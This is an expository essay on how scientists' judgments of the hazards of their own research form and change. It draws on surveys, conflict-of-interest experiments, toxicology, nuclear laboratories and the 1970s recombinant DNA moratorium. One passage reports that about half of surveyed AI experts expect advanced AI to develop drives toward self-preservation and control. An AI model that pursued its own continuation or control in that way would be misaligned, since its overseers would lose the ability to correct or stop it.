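# What changes researchers' beliefs about the risks of their own work

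## What counts as a change of belief, and how it is measured

Scientists and engineers routinely make risk judgments about their own work, estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A virologist decides whether an experiment is safe enough to run, and a software team decides whether a program is fit to release. A mistaken judgment can let dangerous work proceed or stop work that would have done good. The people closest to the research usually see its hazards first and often decide whether to proceed, so their mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

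Much of this research is dual-use, meaning that researchers intend it to do good but someone could also use its results to cause harm. For example, companies that synthesise DNA to order serve ordinary laboratories, but they could also supply someone who wants to build a virus. Misuse risk is the chance that someone deliberately uses a result or tool to cause harm. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, whether through misuse, an accident or a technology that its makers fail to control.

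Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists in AI and biotechnology, many of them senior. Several said their fields governed themselves because, as one biologist complained, "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Yet the scientists with the most immediate power over a technology tended to disregard their influence, while people in neighbouring fields worried about the technology but could do little. Interviewees also liked to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams allow that they may have been wrong about those colleagues, since scientists may care more about such questions than they admit to one another, which makes impressions of what a field believes a poor substitute for measurement.

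### Five outcomes

When someone reports that researchers "became more concerned" about a risk, the change could be any of five things.

| Outcome | What it is | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing that a risk exists | Have you come across this danger before? |
| Probability | The chance a person gives to the harm | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%? |
| Priority | The weight a person gives it against other concerns | Should your field spend money on this before other problems? |
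| Intention | What a person plans to do about it | Will you ask for a safety review of your next project? |
| Conduct | What the person then does | Did the review take place? |

Believing that a risk deserves concern is different from believing that it is large. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2%, and hears others put it at 50%, can consistently think the danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it.

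Awareness of a concept is just as loosely related to belief. In the same survey, 63% of respondents knew nothing about "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Many of them had apparently reached this conclusion without being familiar with the term, so judging their beliefs by whether they knew it would have been misleading.

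Psychologists have measured the gap between intention and conduct in many experiments. They express it as an effect size, or d, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, gives the example of 38 children who listened to a story and answered 20 questions about it, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. The morning group averaged 15.2 correct answers and the afternoon group 17.9. The standard deviation was 3.3, so the effect size is 2.7 divided by 3.3, or about 0.8.

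Few educational programmes achieve that much. Suppose that a course on research hazards produces d = 0.4 on a test of risk awareness. The average trained person then scores above about 66% of untrained people, where 50% would mean that the course had made no difference. The two groups still overlap heavily. Pick one trained and one untrained person at random, and the trained one will have the higher score 61% of the time. (Both conversions assume that scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve and that the groups started out alike.)

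The meta-analysis *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions. Measured in that unit, intentions rose by 0.66 on average and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. A later meta-analysis, *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), pooled experiments that had made people take some risk more seriously. Intentions shifted by 0.31 and behaviour by 0.23. The effects were larger, 0.98 and 0.45, where experimenters had also strengthened people's belief that a precaution would work and that they could carry it out. Both reviews concern behaviour in general. For a scientist, the precaution may mean giving up a paper or a grant, so there is little reason to expect a narrower gap between intention and behaviour.

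### How evaluators look for change

The simplest design is a before-and-after survey. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then had a 35-minute moderated conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. The average probability they gave to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, though it had little room to rise. Most people (54) gave the same probability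 both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it.

The survey had no control group, a set of similar people who answer the same questions twice without attending the event. The textbook chapter *One-Group Designs* gives the standard objection, that nobody can tell what the participants' attitudes would have been otherwise. Outside news can change attitudes, which is a serious worry for a semester-long course but a minor one for a single evening. Even within an hour, people may think harder about a question the second time they answer it.

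Field did include a comparison. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, drawn from Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers, before and after reading a short text. Software randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that left out existential risk. Participants were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the magazine article. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text. A modest effect could easily have gone undetected in groups that small, so the result is evidence mainly against large effects from five minutes of reading.

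Neither study had a follow-up, a second measurement months or years later, so neither can show that a change lasted. In *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities, ethical awareness*, Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026) questioned people between one and twelve years after they had enrolled. They compared 65 former students of an engineering ethics course at Virginia Tech with 68 people from the same graduate programme who had not taken it. When asked to rank nine elements of a satisfying career, the former students placed contact with people whose lives they might affect fourth, and the comparison group placed it sixth. Nearly all of that difference came from the most recent students, those of 2018 to 2020. The effect may fade with time. But the pattern could also reflect the teachers' changes to the course material in 2018, or differences that existed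 before the course, since the students chose to take it and were not measured beforehand.

The same survey shows how self-report, which means asking people what they think or do instead of observing it, can mislead. Of the course's former students, 35% said they had knowingly behaved unethically at least once, compared with 13% of the others. Perhaps the course attracted people who already felt guilty about something, or it may have taught students to recognise their lapses or admit to them. A course that made students more honest about their behaviour could therefore appear to have made their behaviour worse.

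Researchers tend to rate themselves generously. *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with others in their field. About 44% rated themselves above their peers and fewer than 1% below. Training can also change the standard people use to rate themselves. People often overrate their knowledge before a course and rate it lower afterwards because they have found out how much there is to know, so real learning can look like a decline. The evaluators of *Just Research*, a training programme for research staff, therefore waited until the end to ask participants to rate themselves as they were now and as they had been before the training. This keeps the standard the same for both ratings, but the earlier one relies on memory.

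Demand effects, in which people give the answer they think the questioner wants, are a further difficulty. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers were hoping for across 11 standard tasks, and estimated bounds on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design normally deals with the problem. These findings are fairly reassuring for a well-run experiment, though 0.13 is more than a third of the 0.31 by which heightened risk appraisals move intentions. They are less reassuring for a poll taken in a lecture hall minutes after a speaker has argued for one of the answers. Kestin and Soares kept their poll anonymous, but concede that this reduces social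 pressure without removing it.

Selection can produce a difference between groups, or a change over time, even when nobody has changed their mind, because the people who join, leave or answer differ from those who do not. The Harvard audience had come to hear about a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already in the 40 to 60% range before the talk began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Selection can also occur between two surveys of the same crowd. Forty people answered before the Harvard talk but not after it, and if the unpersuaded were quicker to leave, the answers from the remaining 89 would overstate the effect. Field emailed the questionnaire to 1,090 people and roughly one in ten replied, probably those most interested in the subject.

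### More worry is not more accuracy

Even if an evaluator has dealt with these problems and a group of scientists really does worry more than before, the scientists' judgment may have become better or worse. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but an evaluator can ask whether the size of a change in belief fits the evidence behind it.

Take a person who gives a danger a 5% chance. In the form of odds, that is 1 to 19. The person now meets a piece of evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, is to multiply the odds by that ratio:

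new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 19) × 4 = 4 to 19

Four chances out of 23 is about 17%. A jump from 5% to 60% would take evidence more than 28 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so a person who made that jump would need some other reason, and so would someone who moved only to 6%. The rule also works downwards. Evidence four times as likely if the danger is *not* real should bring the same person from 5% to a little over 1%. A training programme that had this effect on people who were too worried would be a success.

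The Harvard paper also uses a likelihood ratio, but for a different purpose. Kestin and Soares report a ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in probability estimates, which measures the strength of the evidence that the audience shifted upwards, not whether AI is dangerous. For a listener, the relevant ratio is how much more likely the speaker would be to make so good a case if the danger were real than if it were not. A capable advocate can give a persuasive talk either way, so listeners should give little weight to persuasiveness alone and update mainly on facts and arguments that are new to them. The answers fit this to some degree. Fifteen people with little earlier exposure raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, while none of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to move on hearing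 it again. But a one-sided case would also sway newcomers most easily, and the survey results cannot separate the two explanations. Confidence rose along with the estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine updating, though successful persuasion would have raised it too.

### Rival explanations

There are six competing explanations for why scientists' judgments of risk change or fail to change. The first is missing knowledge. In Field's survey, people who knew the concepts of AI safety were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and worried people may simply read more about safety. The second is personal interest, since careers and salaries can encourage motivated reasoning (going easy on evidence for a conclusion one wants). Fondness for a field can also make it seem less dangerous through the affect heuristic, the habit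 of judging risk and benefit from a single feeling of liking or dislike. The third is direct experience, which may change beliefs when argument cannot. Some of the scientists whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected research culture to change quickly after a prominent disaster. The fourth is the views of peers, which matter if people take their cue from what colleagues treat as respectable or eccentric. The fifth is required procedures, which can change conduct without changing belief. One microbiologist pointed out in those interviews that a researcher who ignores the rules does not get the funding. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports no support for its main hypothesis about an intervention on individuals, and suggests reforming research environments instead. The sixth is turnover, which doesn't require anyone to change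 their mind. A couple of the interviewees noticed more concern about catastrophe among younger researchers, and if they were right, a field's average level of concern will rise as its older members retire.

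## How experts judge hazards they help to create

If personal interest shapes risk judgments, scientists who work for the makers of a hazardous product should think it safer than equally qualified scientists elsewhere do. Toxicologists, who study the harmful effects of chemicals, are a good group for testing this because many work for industry and many for universities or government, but all rely on the same kind of evidence. Much of it comes from studies in which researchers give rats and mice large doses of a chemical over two years and count the tumours. Someone then has to decide what the result means for people exposed to much smaller amounts.

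### Employers and fields

*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The full survey was published in 1992. The toxicologists were much less alarmed by chemicals than the residents, and knowledge explains part of the difference. Many residents thought that even a small exposure to a cancer-causing substance made harm almost certain, while toxicologists know that the harm depends on the dose. But the toxicologists also disagreed among themselves, partly according to who employed them.

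Members of the same research group later surveyed toxicologists in Canada (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, *Intuitive Toxicology II*) and Britain (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*). In all three countries, they asked whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if there is evidence that it does so in animals. The percentages are the shares who agreed.

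| Survey | Toxicologists who replied | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (published 1992) | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada (1993) | 150 of 490 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain (1994) | 312 of 857 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Motivated reasoning should lower industry scientists' trust in a method specifically when its results are unwelcome. This can be checked because the Canadian and British questionnaires also included a general question, with no mention of cancer, about whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. On that question, industry toxicologists expressed about as much trust in animal tests as academics did, or more. In Canada, 68% of industry toxicologists and 72% of academics agreed that the tests were reliable predictors. When the question specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement in Canada fell by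 26 percentage points in industry and 13 in universities. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry, from 52% to 30%, and hardly changed among academics.

The difference may also have an innocent explanation. Very high doses can cause tumours by damaging tissue in ways that ordinary doses would not, and 85.5% of British respondents thought that animal studies overstate human risk for reasons of this kind. Toxicologists in industry do more product testing, so they may have seen more false alarms. The two groups may also differ in general outlook. British academics rated prescription drugs and workplace chemicals as riskier than industry scientists did, but they also gave higher ratings to alcohol and suntanning, in which a chemical company has little stake. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38% of the academic respondents and 23% of those in industry.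 Slovic and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the causes. The samples were also small. The ten-point gap between British academics and industry scientists is based on roughly 82 and 116 people and could be due to chance, so the agreement between the three surveys is stronger evidence than any one of them.

Toxicology leaves a lot of room for preferences to affect judgments. The Canadian and British respondents also read a summary of a real study of bromoethane, an industrial chemical identified only as "Chemical B". They judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. Only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with the majority of the official expert panel on all four. When competent people read the same evidence so differently, a scientist can lean towards the convenient reading without making an obvious mistake.

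*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), a larger survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that views of the risks of nuclear energy and its waste varied with both field and employer. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. Because the comparison allowed for field, the difference between employers can't be explained simply by physicists being both less worried and more often employed by nuclear laboratories. The survey doesn't show whether employers had changed anyone's mind or had attracted people who were already unworried.

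### What an assigned role does to private judgment

Experiments can test whether a job changes a person's judgment by assigning the job. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, began with 139 professional auditors, who read five difficult accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those "hired" by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%, a modest effect size of about 0.37. But the roles were hypothetical, nobody had to justify an answer, and every participant had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

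In the second experiment, 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, took part in groups of four. One person was selling a company, one was buying it, and each had an agent. The agents first advised their own side, then each wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The experimenter told them to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. An agent who had only been pretending for the client's sake could now stop. Yet the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, an effect size of about 1.2.

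Moore and colleagues detected no effect of pay on the agents' private valuations, whether agents earned a commission on the deal, hoped for further business from their client or received a flat $9. In a third experiment every agent received the flat fee, and the two groups' valuations still differed by $5.2 million, so acting for someone was apparently enough to produce a gap. If the same holds in science, a rule against financial stakes would leave much of the bias in place, because a researcher with no shares in a project can still have spent years arguing for it to funders and colleagues.

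The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million. Those effects would explain a gap of $1 million, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. Moore and colleagues think that people recall arguments for their own side more easily after making them, and also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have said. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the general process "moral seduction", in which professionals become compromised without noticing.

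A $3 bonus gives people little reason to be accurate, and valuing a company differs from judging whether a virus could escape. A virologist has a stronger one, since anyone who is wrong about an escape may be the first to fall ill. On the other hand, the agents held their roles for only one session, while a scientist may hold one for thirty years.

### Liking a technology

People can also misjudge a hazard without having taken a side, because they like or dislike the thing itself. Riskier activities tend to have greater benefits, since societies ban or abandon those that are dangerous and useless, but people tend to judge riskier activities as less beneficial. Those who think nuclear power very useful, for example, usually also think it fairly safe. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether the affect heuristic, the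 use of such feelings to judge both risk and benefit, explains this pattern.

Their first experiment used time pressure, on the reasoning that hurried people lean more on feeling. Fifty-four Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as pesticides and cars, some at leisure and some with about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.12 for the unhurried students and −0.37 for the hurried ones. (A correlation runs from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together.)

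In the second experiment, more than 200 American students read short texts that covered only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Among those who read about nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text had not mentioned benefits. When a text succeeded in changing the rating it addressed, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication published in 2021, found the same negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two larger studies.

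These participants were students, and experts can rely on more than feeling. The Canadian toxicologists still showed a weaker version of the pattern. Those who gave higher average ratings to hazards of all kinds, from street drugs to nuclear power, were less likely to agree that chemicals had done more good than harm to health (a correlation of −0.34). They also tended to judge an unnamed rubber additive to be more toxic after reading its test results (0.24), though their general attitudes accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those judgments. A review, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that worldviews and values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Scientists are usually working at those limits when they assess new technologies.

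Researchers who hear good news about a project's usefulness may wrongly see it as safer. Evaluators of courses on research hazards could look for the reverse effect by asking participants about benefits as well as risks. If a course that covers only hazards also lowers participants' opinion of the research's benefits, it has probably changed how they feel about the field as well as what they know.

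### Why uneventful experience reassures

Researchers also learn about risk from their own projects, most of which end without an accident. Suppose that every project of a certain type carries a 1% chance of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of completing one project safely is 0.99, and the chance of completing 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If each project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, 100 people who each run 50 projects will have around 50 disasters between them, but these will happen to only about 40 of the people. The other 60 or so can truthfully say that they have never had a disaster in their careers.

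A clean record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk per project is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of completing fifty projects safely is 60.5% if the risk is 1% and 95.1% if it is 0.1%. After fifty safe projects, by Bayes' rule, the researcher should lower the probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 39%. The evidence is even weaker for rarer disasters. Fifty safe projects should barely change a researcher's belief about whether the risk is one in 10,000 or zero.

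Experiments suggest that people adjust their beliefs too much. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students a series of choices between two options. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half the students read these odds, while the rest had to discover them by clicking on two buttons as often as they liked and seeing the results. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

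Small samples explain a good deal of this. The students typically clicked about 15 times before deciding, and across the six problems 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would imply. Researchers disagree about whether this is the whole explanation. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe other researchers' argument that it is, but argue that people also give too little weight to rare events for reasons other than chance in what they sample. A shared record of accidents across all laboratories should correct the problem if small samples are the only cause, but it won't be enough if people also discount rare events they have seen.

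People who learn about a rare event from a description also err, tending to choose as if it were more likely than it is. Researchers know a hazard mainly from uneventful days at work, while outsiders know it mainly from reports of what might happen. The two groups could therefore disagree even if neither had an interest to protect, with outsiders too worried and researchers not worried enough. Nathan and Hyams recount that in the dispute over bird flu experiments in the 2010s, the researchers who ran the experiments argued that their critics overstated the chance of an escape.

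Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, can increase false confidence when they ought to correct it. In one experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving in weather that might damage it. Everyone knew the odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on. In another, people judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck nearly as favourably as one whose mission had gone well.

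A laboratory could estimate its risk by counting near misses instead of disasters. Suppose it has completed 50 projects without a disaster but has had five close calls, each with a one in five chance of becoming a disaster. That amounts to one expected disaster in 50 projects, or a risk of 2% per project. The one in five chance is hard to estimate, and staff may set it too low because they would rather credit their safety equipment than luck for an escape.

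### Inside laboratories

Hour-long experiments cannot show how such judgments develop over a career. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent a long period in the late 1980s among scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Some were liberals, many went to church, and many had come for the physics and the working conditions rather than from any conviction about weapons. At the laboratory they came to share a belief that they were building the weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Nuclear tests contributed to this belief, because each one that went as planned strengthened the scientists' sense that people like them had the weapons under control.

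Gusterson's account suggests that working at Livermore changed people's views, because their opinions had differed when they arrived. The account is not conclusive, since he met them after they had joined, they may have misremembered what they once thought, and people who could not accept the work had left or never applied. Even if the work did change their views, those views were not necessarily wrong, and their confidence doesn't settle whether deterrence makes nuclear war less likely.

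Joseph Rotblat's case is unusual because he left a project when his reason for joining it no longer held. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and he left Los Alamos. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and he recalled their reasons in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

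This is one dissenter's recollection after four decades. If it is right, better information about the danger would have changed little. The colleagues Rotblat describes thought the bomb was dangerous, and some shared his view of the German programme. They disagreed with him about what they should do in response to the news, which is a matter of priorities and intentions rather than probability.

The AI and biotechnology researchers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed gave similar reasons. A senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it "boring and distressing". Another researcher thought the pleasure of discovery was so strong that scientists would find a reason to pursue any work, however dangerous. The same interviewee had seen people with technical skills leave policy work in Washington for better-paid research in California. A computer scientist said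 colleagues knew that someone would have to build institutions to control what they were making, but thought of it as somebody else's job.

Nathan and Hyams call this outlook the "engineering mindset". It differs from the bias that Moore and colleagues measured, because the agents in that study made a valuation and got it wrong, whereas a researcher absorbed in a technical problem may never estimate the danger at all. Asking such a researcher for an estimate, with reasons, might do more good than trying to correct for bias. One interviewee also described the influence of experience, saying that biologists had concluded from the safe record of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, that there had never been anything to worry about.

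### Bias or selection

The differences that surveys find between employers and between fields may arise because people choose work that fits their existing beliefs. People who think nuclear power is safe are more likely to become nuclear engineers, and a toxicologist who distrusts the chemical industry will probably not apply to it for a job. Such choices could produce every gap in the toxicology table even if no employer had influenced anyone. They are unlikely to be the only cause, since the agents in the experiments of Moore and colleagues became biased even though they had not chosen their sides. But those experiments do not measure how much of the gap between industry and academic toxicologists is due to bias. People with a stake in a technology also do not always play down its dangers. Staff of AI companies, for example, have publicly warned about their own industry.

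In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk: Myth or Reality?*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social characteristics, such as sex and education, that are linked to lower risk ratings in any group.

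*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues for a federal weapons laboratory, compares what appears to be the same sample of 1,011 scientists with other groups in Colorado and New Mexico who were asked identical questions. A quarter of the scientists thought that permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "a lot of" or "extreme" risk, compared with 27% of state legislators and 56% of the public. Few of the legislators can have been experts on radioactive waste, so something other than expertise that they shared with the scientists, perhaps income, education or trust in institutions, may explain much of the difference between the scientists and the public.

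Rowe and Wright's criticism applies less to comparisons between groups of experts. Toxicologists in industry and in universities have similar training, so education cannot explain much of the gap between them, though sex and experience might. To distinguish bias from selection, researchers need designs in which the two would produce different results.

| Design | If the role biases judgment | If people select themselves |
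|---|---|---|
| Survey scientists already in their jobs | Employers' groups differ | Employers' groups differ |
| Question students before they take jobs, and again years later | Views diverge after they start work | Views already differ before they start |
| Assign people to a side at random | The sides come to differ | The sides stay alike |
| Give scientists the same safety data, with the maker's name hidden from a random half | Employees are more lenient when they know the product is their employer's | Employees are equally lenient either way |

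Surveys that adjust for age, sex and field still belong in the top row, because they cannot adjust for opinions that nobody measured before people took their jobs. Questioning students early and following them is the most informative design for real careers, but it takes years, and those who drop out of the study may differ from those who remain. Random assignment gives the clearest answer about cause, but only for roles that an experimenter can assign. Hiding the maker's name is easy, and the toxicology researchers came close to it when they disguised bromoethane as "Chemical B". But they hid the chemical's name from everyone, so they could not test whether knowing it would have changed the answers.

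Bias and selection can make a field equally overconfident, but they require different remedies. If scientists become more lenient about risk because they advocate for a project, an institution should get its risk estimates from people who have not yet had to defend the work. If the field attracts people who were never worried about its risks, the institution will need assessors who chose a different field, because keeping the field's scientists out of advocacy will not help.

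## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s and bird flu in the 2010s

Twice in the past fifty years or so, biologists have stopped their own experiments because the results might start an epidemic. The first dispute was over recombinant DNA. Within about four years of asking for a moratorium, several of its leaders had decided they had exaggerated the danger. The second dispute, over bird flu viruses altered to spread between mammals, has continued through several changes in American policy. Letters, votes and interviews from both disputes show what individual scientists said they believed at different times, which a single survey of toxicologists cannot show.

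### A telephone call

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where it alarmed Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on the staff. Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). He feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes could get into people.

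Berg at first saw no reason for alarm, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Laboratory workers had handled SV40 without apparent harm, and millions of people had received polio vaccine from a period when some batches contained it. He then asked other scientists what they thought, including virologists who worked with SV40, and by the autumn he had told his team that they would postpone putting the DNA into bacteria. In *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (Berg, 2000), an oral history recorded in 1997, he explains that he could not be sure bacteria carrying the DNA would stay out of people's intestines. The conversations clearly changed what he did, but they may have changed his estimate of the danger much less, since a person can think harm is unlikely and still decide not to risk it.

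Berg also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on tumour viruses, which about 100 researchers attended in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no evidence that any of the viruses they studied caused cancer in people. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had been worried enough to restrict who could have samples of his own hybrid viruses. He said the meeting left him less concerned about laboratory viruses. Money was already part of the discussion. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, said the National Cancer Institute must either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless.

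### The moratorium and the vote

Few laboratories could have copied Berg's method of joining DNA. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed one that almost anybody could use, and Berg recalls that this made him worry more about who would do the work. Many biochemists had never learned to handle germs. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured bacteria down the drain. At a conference that June, two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and after about half an hour the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which put Berg in charge of a committee.

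In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signers could not point to any accident or experimental result showing harm. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed the moratorium.

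About 150 scientists gathered at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the moratorium. On the second day Watson, who had signed the letter, called for lifting it without the strict safeguard categories that a working group had just proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Berg suspects that Watson had worked out what secure laboratories would cost Cold Spring Harbor and how far it would fall behind without them, but allows that he may also have honestly concluded that the letter was a mistake. Watson kept to that view, later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response", Distillations reports. The timing is consistent with both motivated reasoning and an honest change of mind.

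Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, did more than anyone to bring the others to agreement. He asked whether anyone present believed that the work carried no hazard at all. This was much easier to answer than how large the hazard was, because people with very different estimates could give the same answer. Brenner also promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which offered a way to resume work while reducing the risk. In the 2014 meta-analysis of risk appraisals, warnings likewise had more effect on people who also came to believe in a precaution.

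On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what could happen to scientists whose experiments hurt someone, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it drew up its rules, writes that this made the scientists more determined to close ranks. The next morning they accepted a provisional statement that most work could proceed with safeguards matched to its estimated danger. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it. Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought an accident was, so the vote shows how many would accept the rules but is little evidence of what they believed about the risk.

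The NIH issued its guidelines in mid-1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed cabinets and airlocks (P4), and three levels of biological containment. At the second biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

### How the fear faded

Some of the reassuring evidence had been available at Asilomar. Two British bacteriologists presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb this. Two years later, at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines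 for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot treats this consensus as a step towards looser rules.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, changed his mind after working on the problem himself. In 1974 he had answered the moratorium letter with a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions, and he gave up some of his own experiments. His laboratory then spent months breeding a disabled strain of K-12 to meet the new rules, and learned that even the ordinary strain had difficulty surviving in the gut. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of the NIH that he no longer thought work with these bacteria endangered the public. Convenience is a weaker explanation for his reversal than for Watson's, because Curtiss had publicly committed himself to the opposite view.

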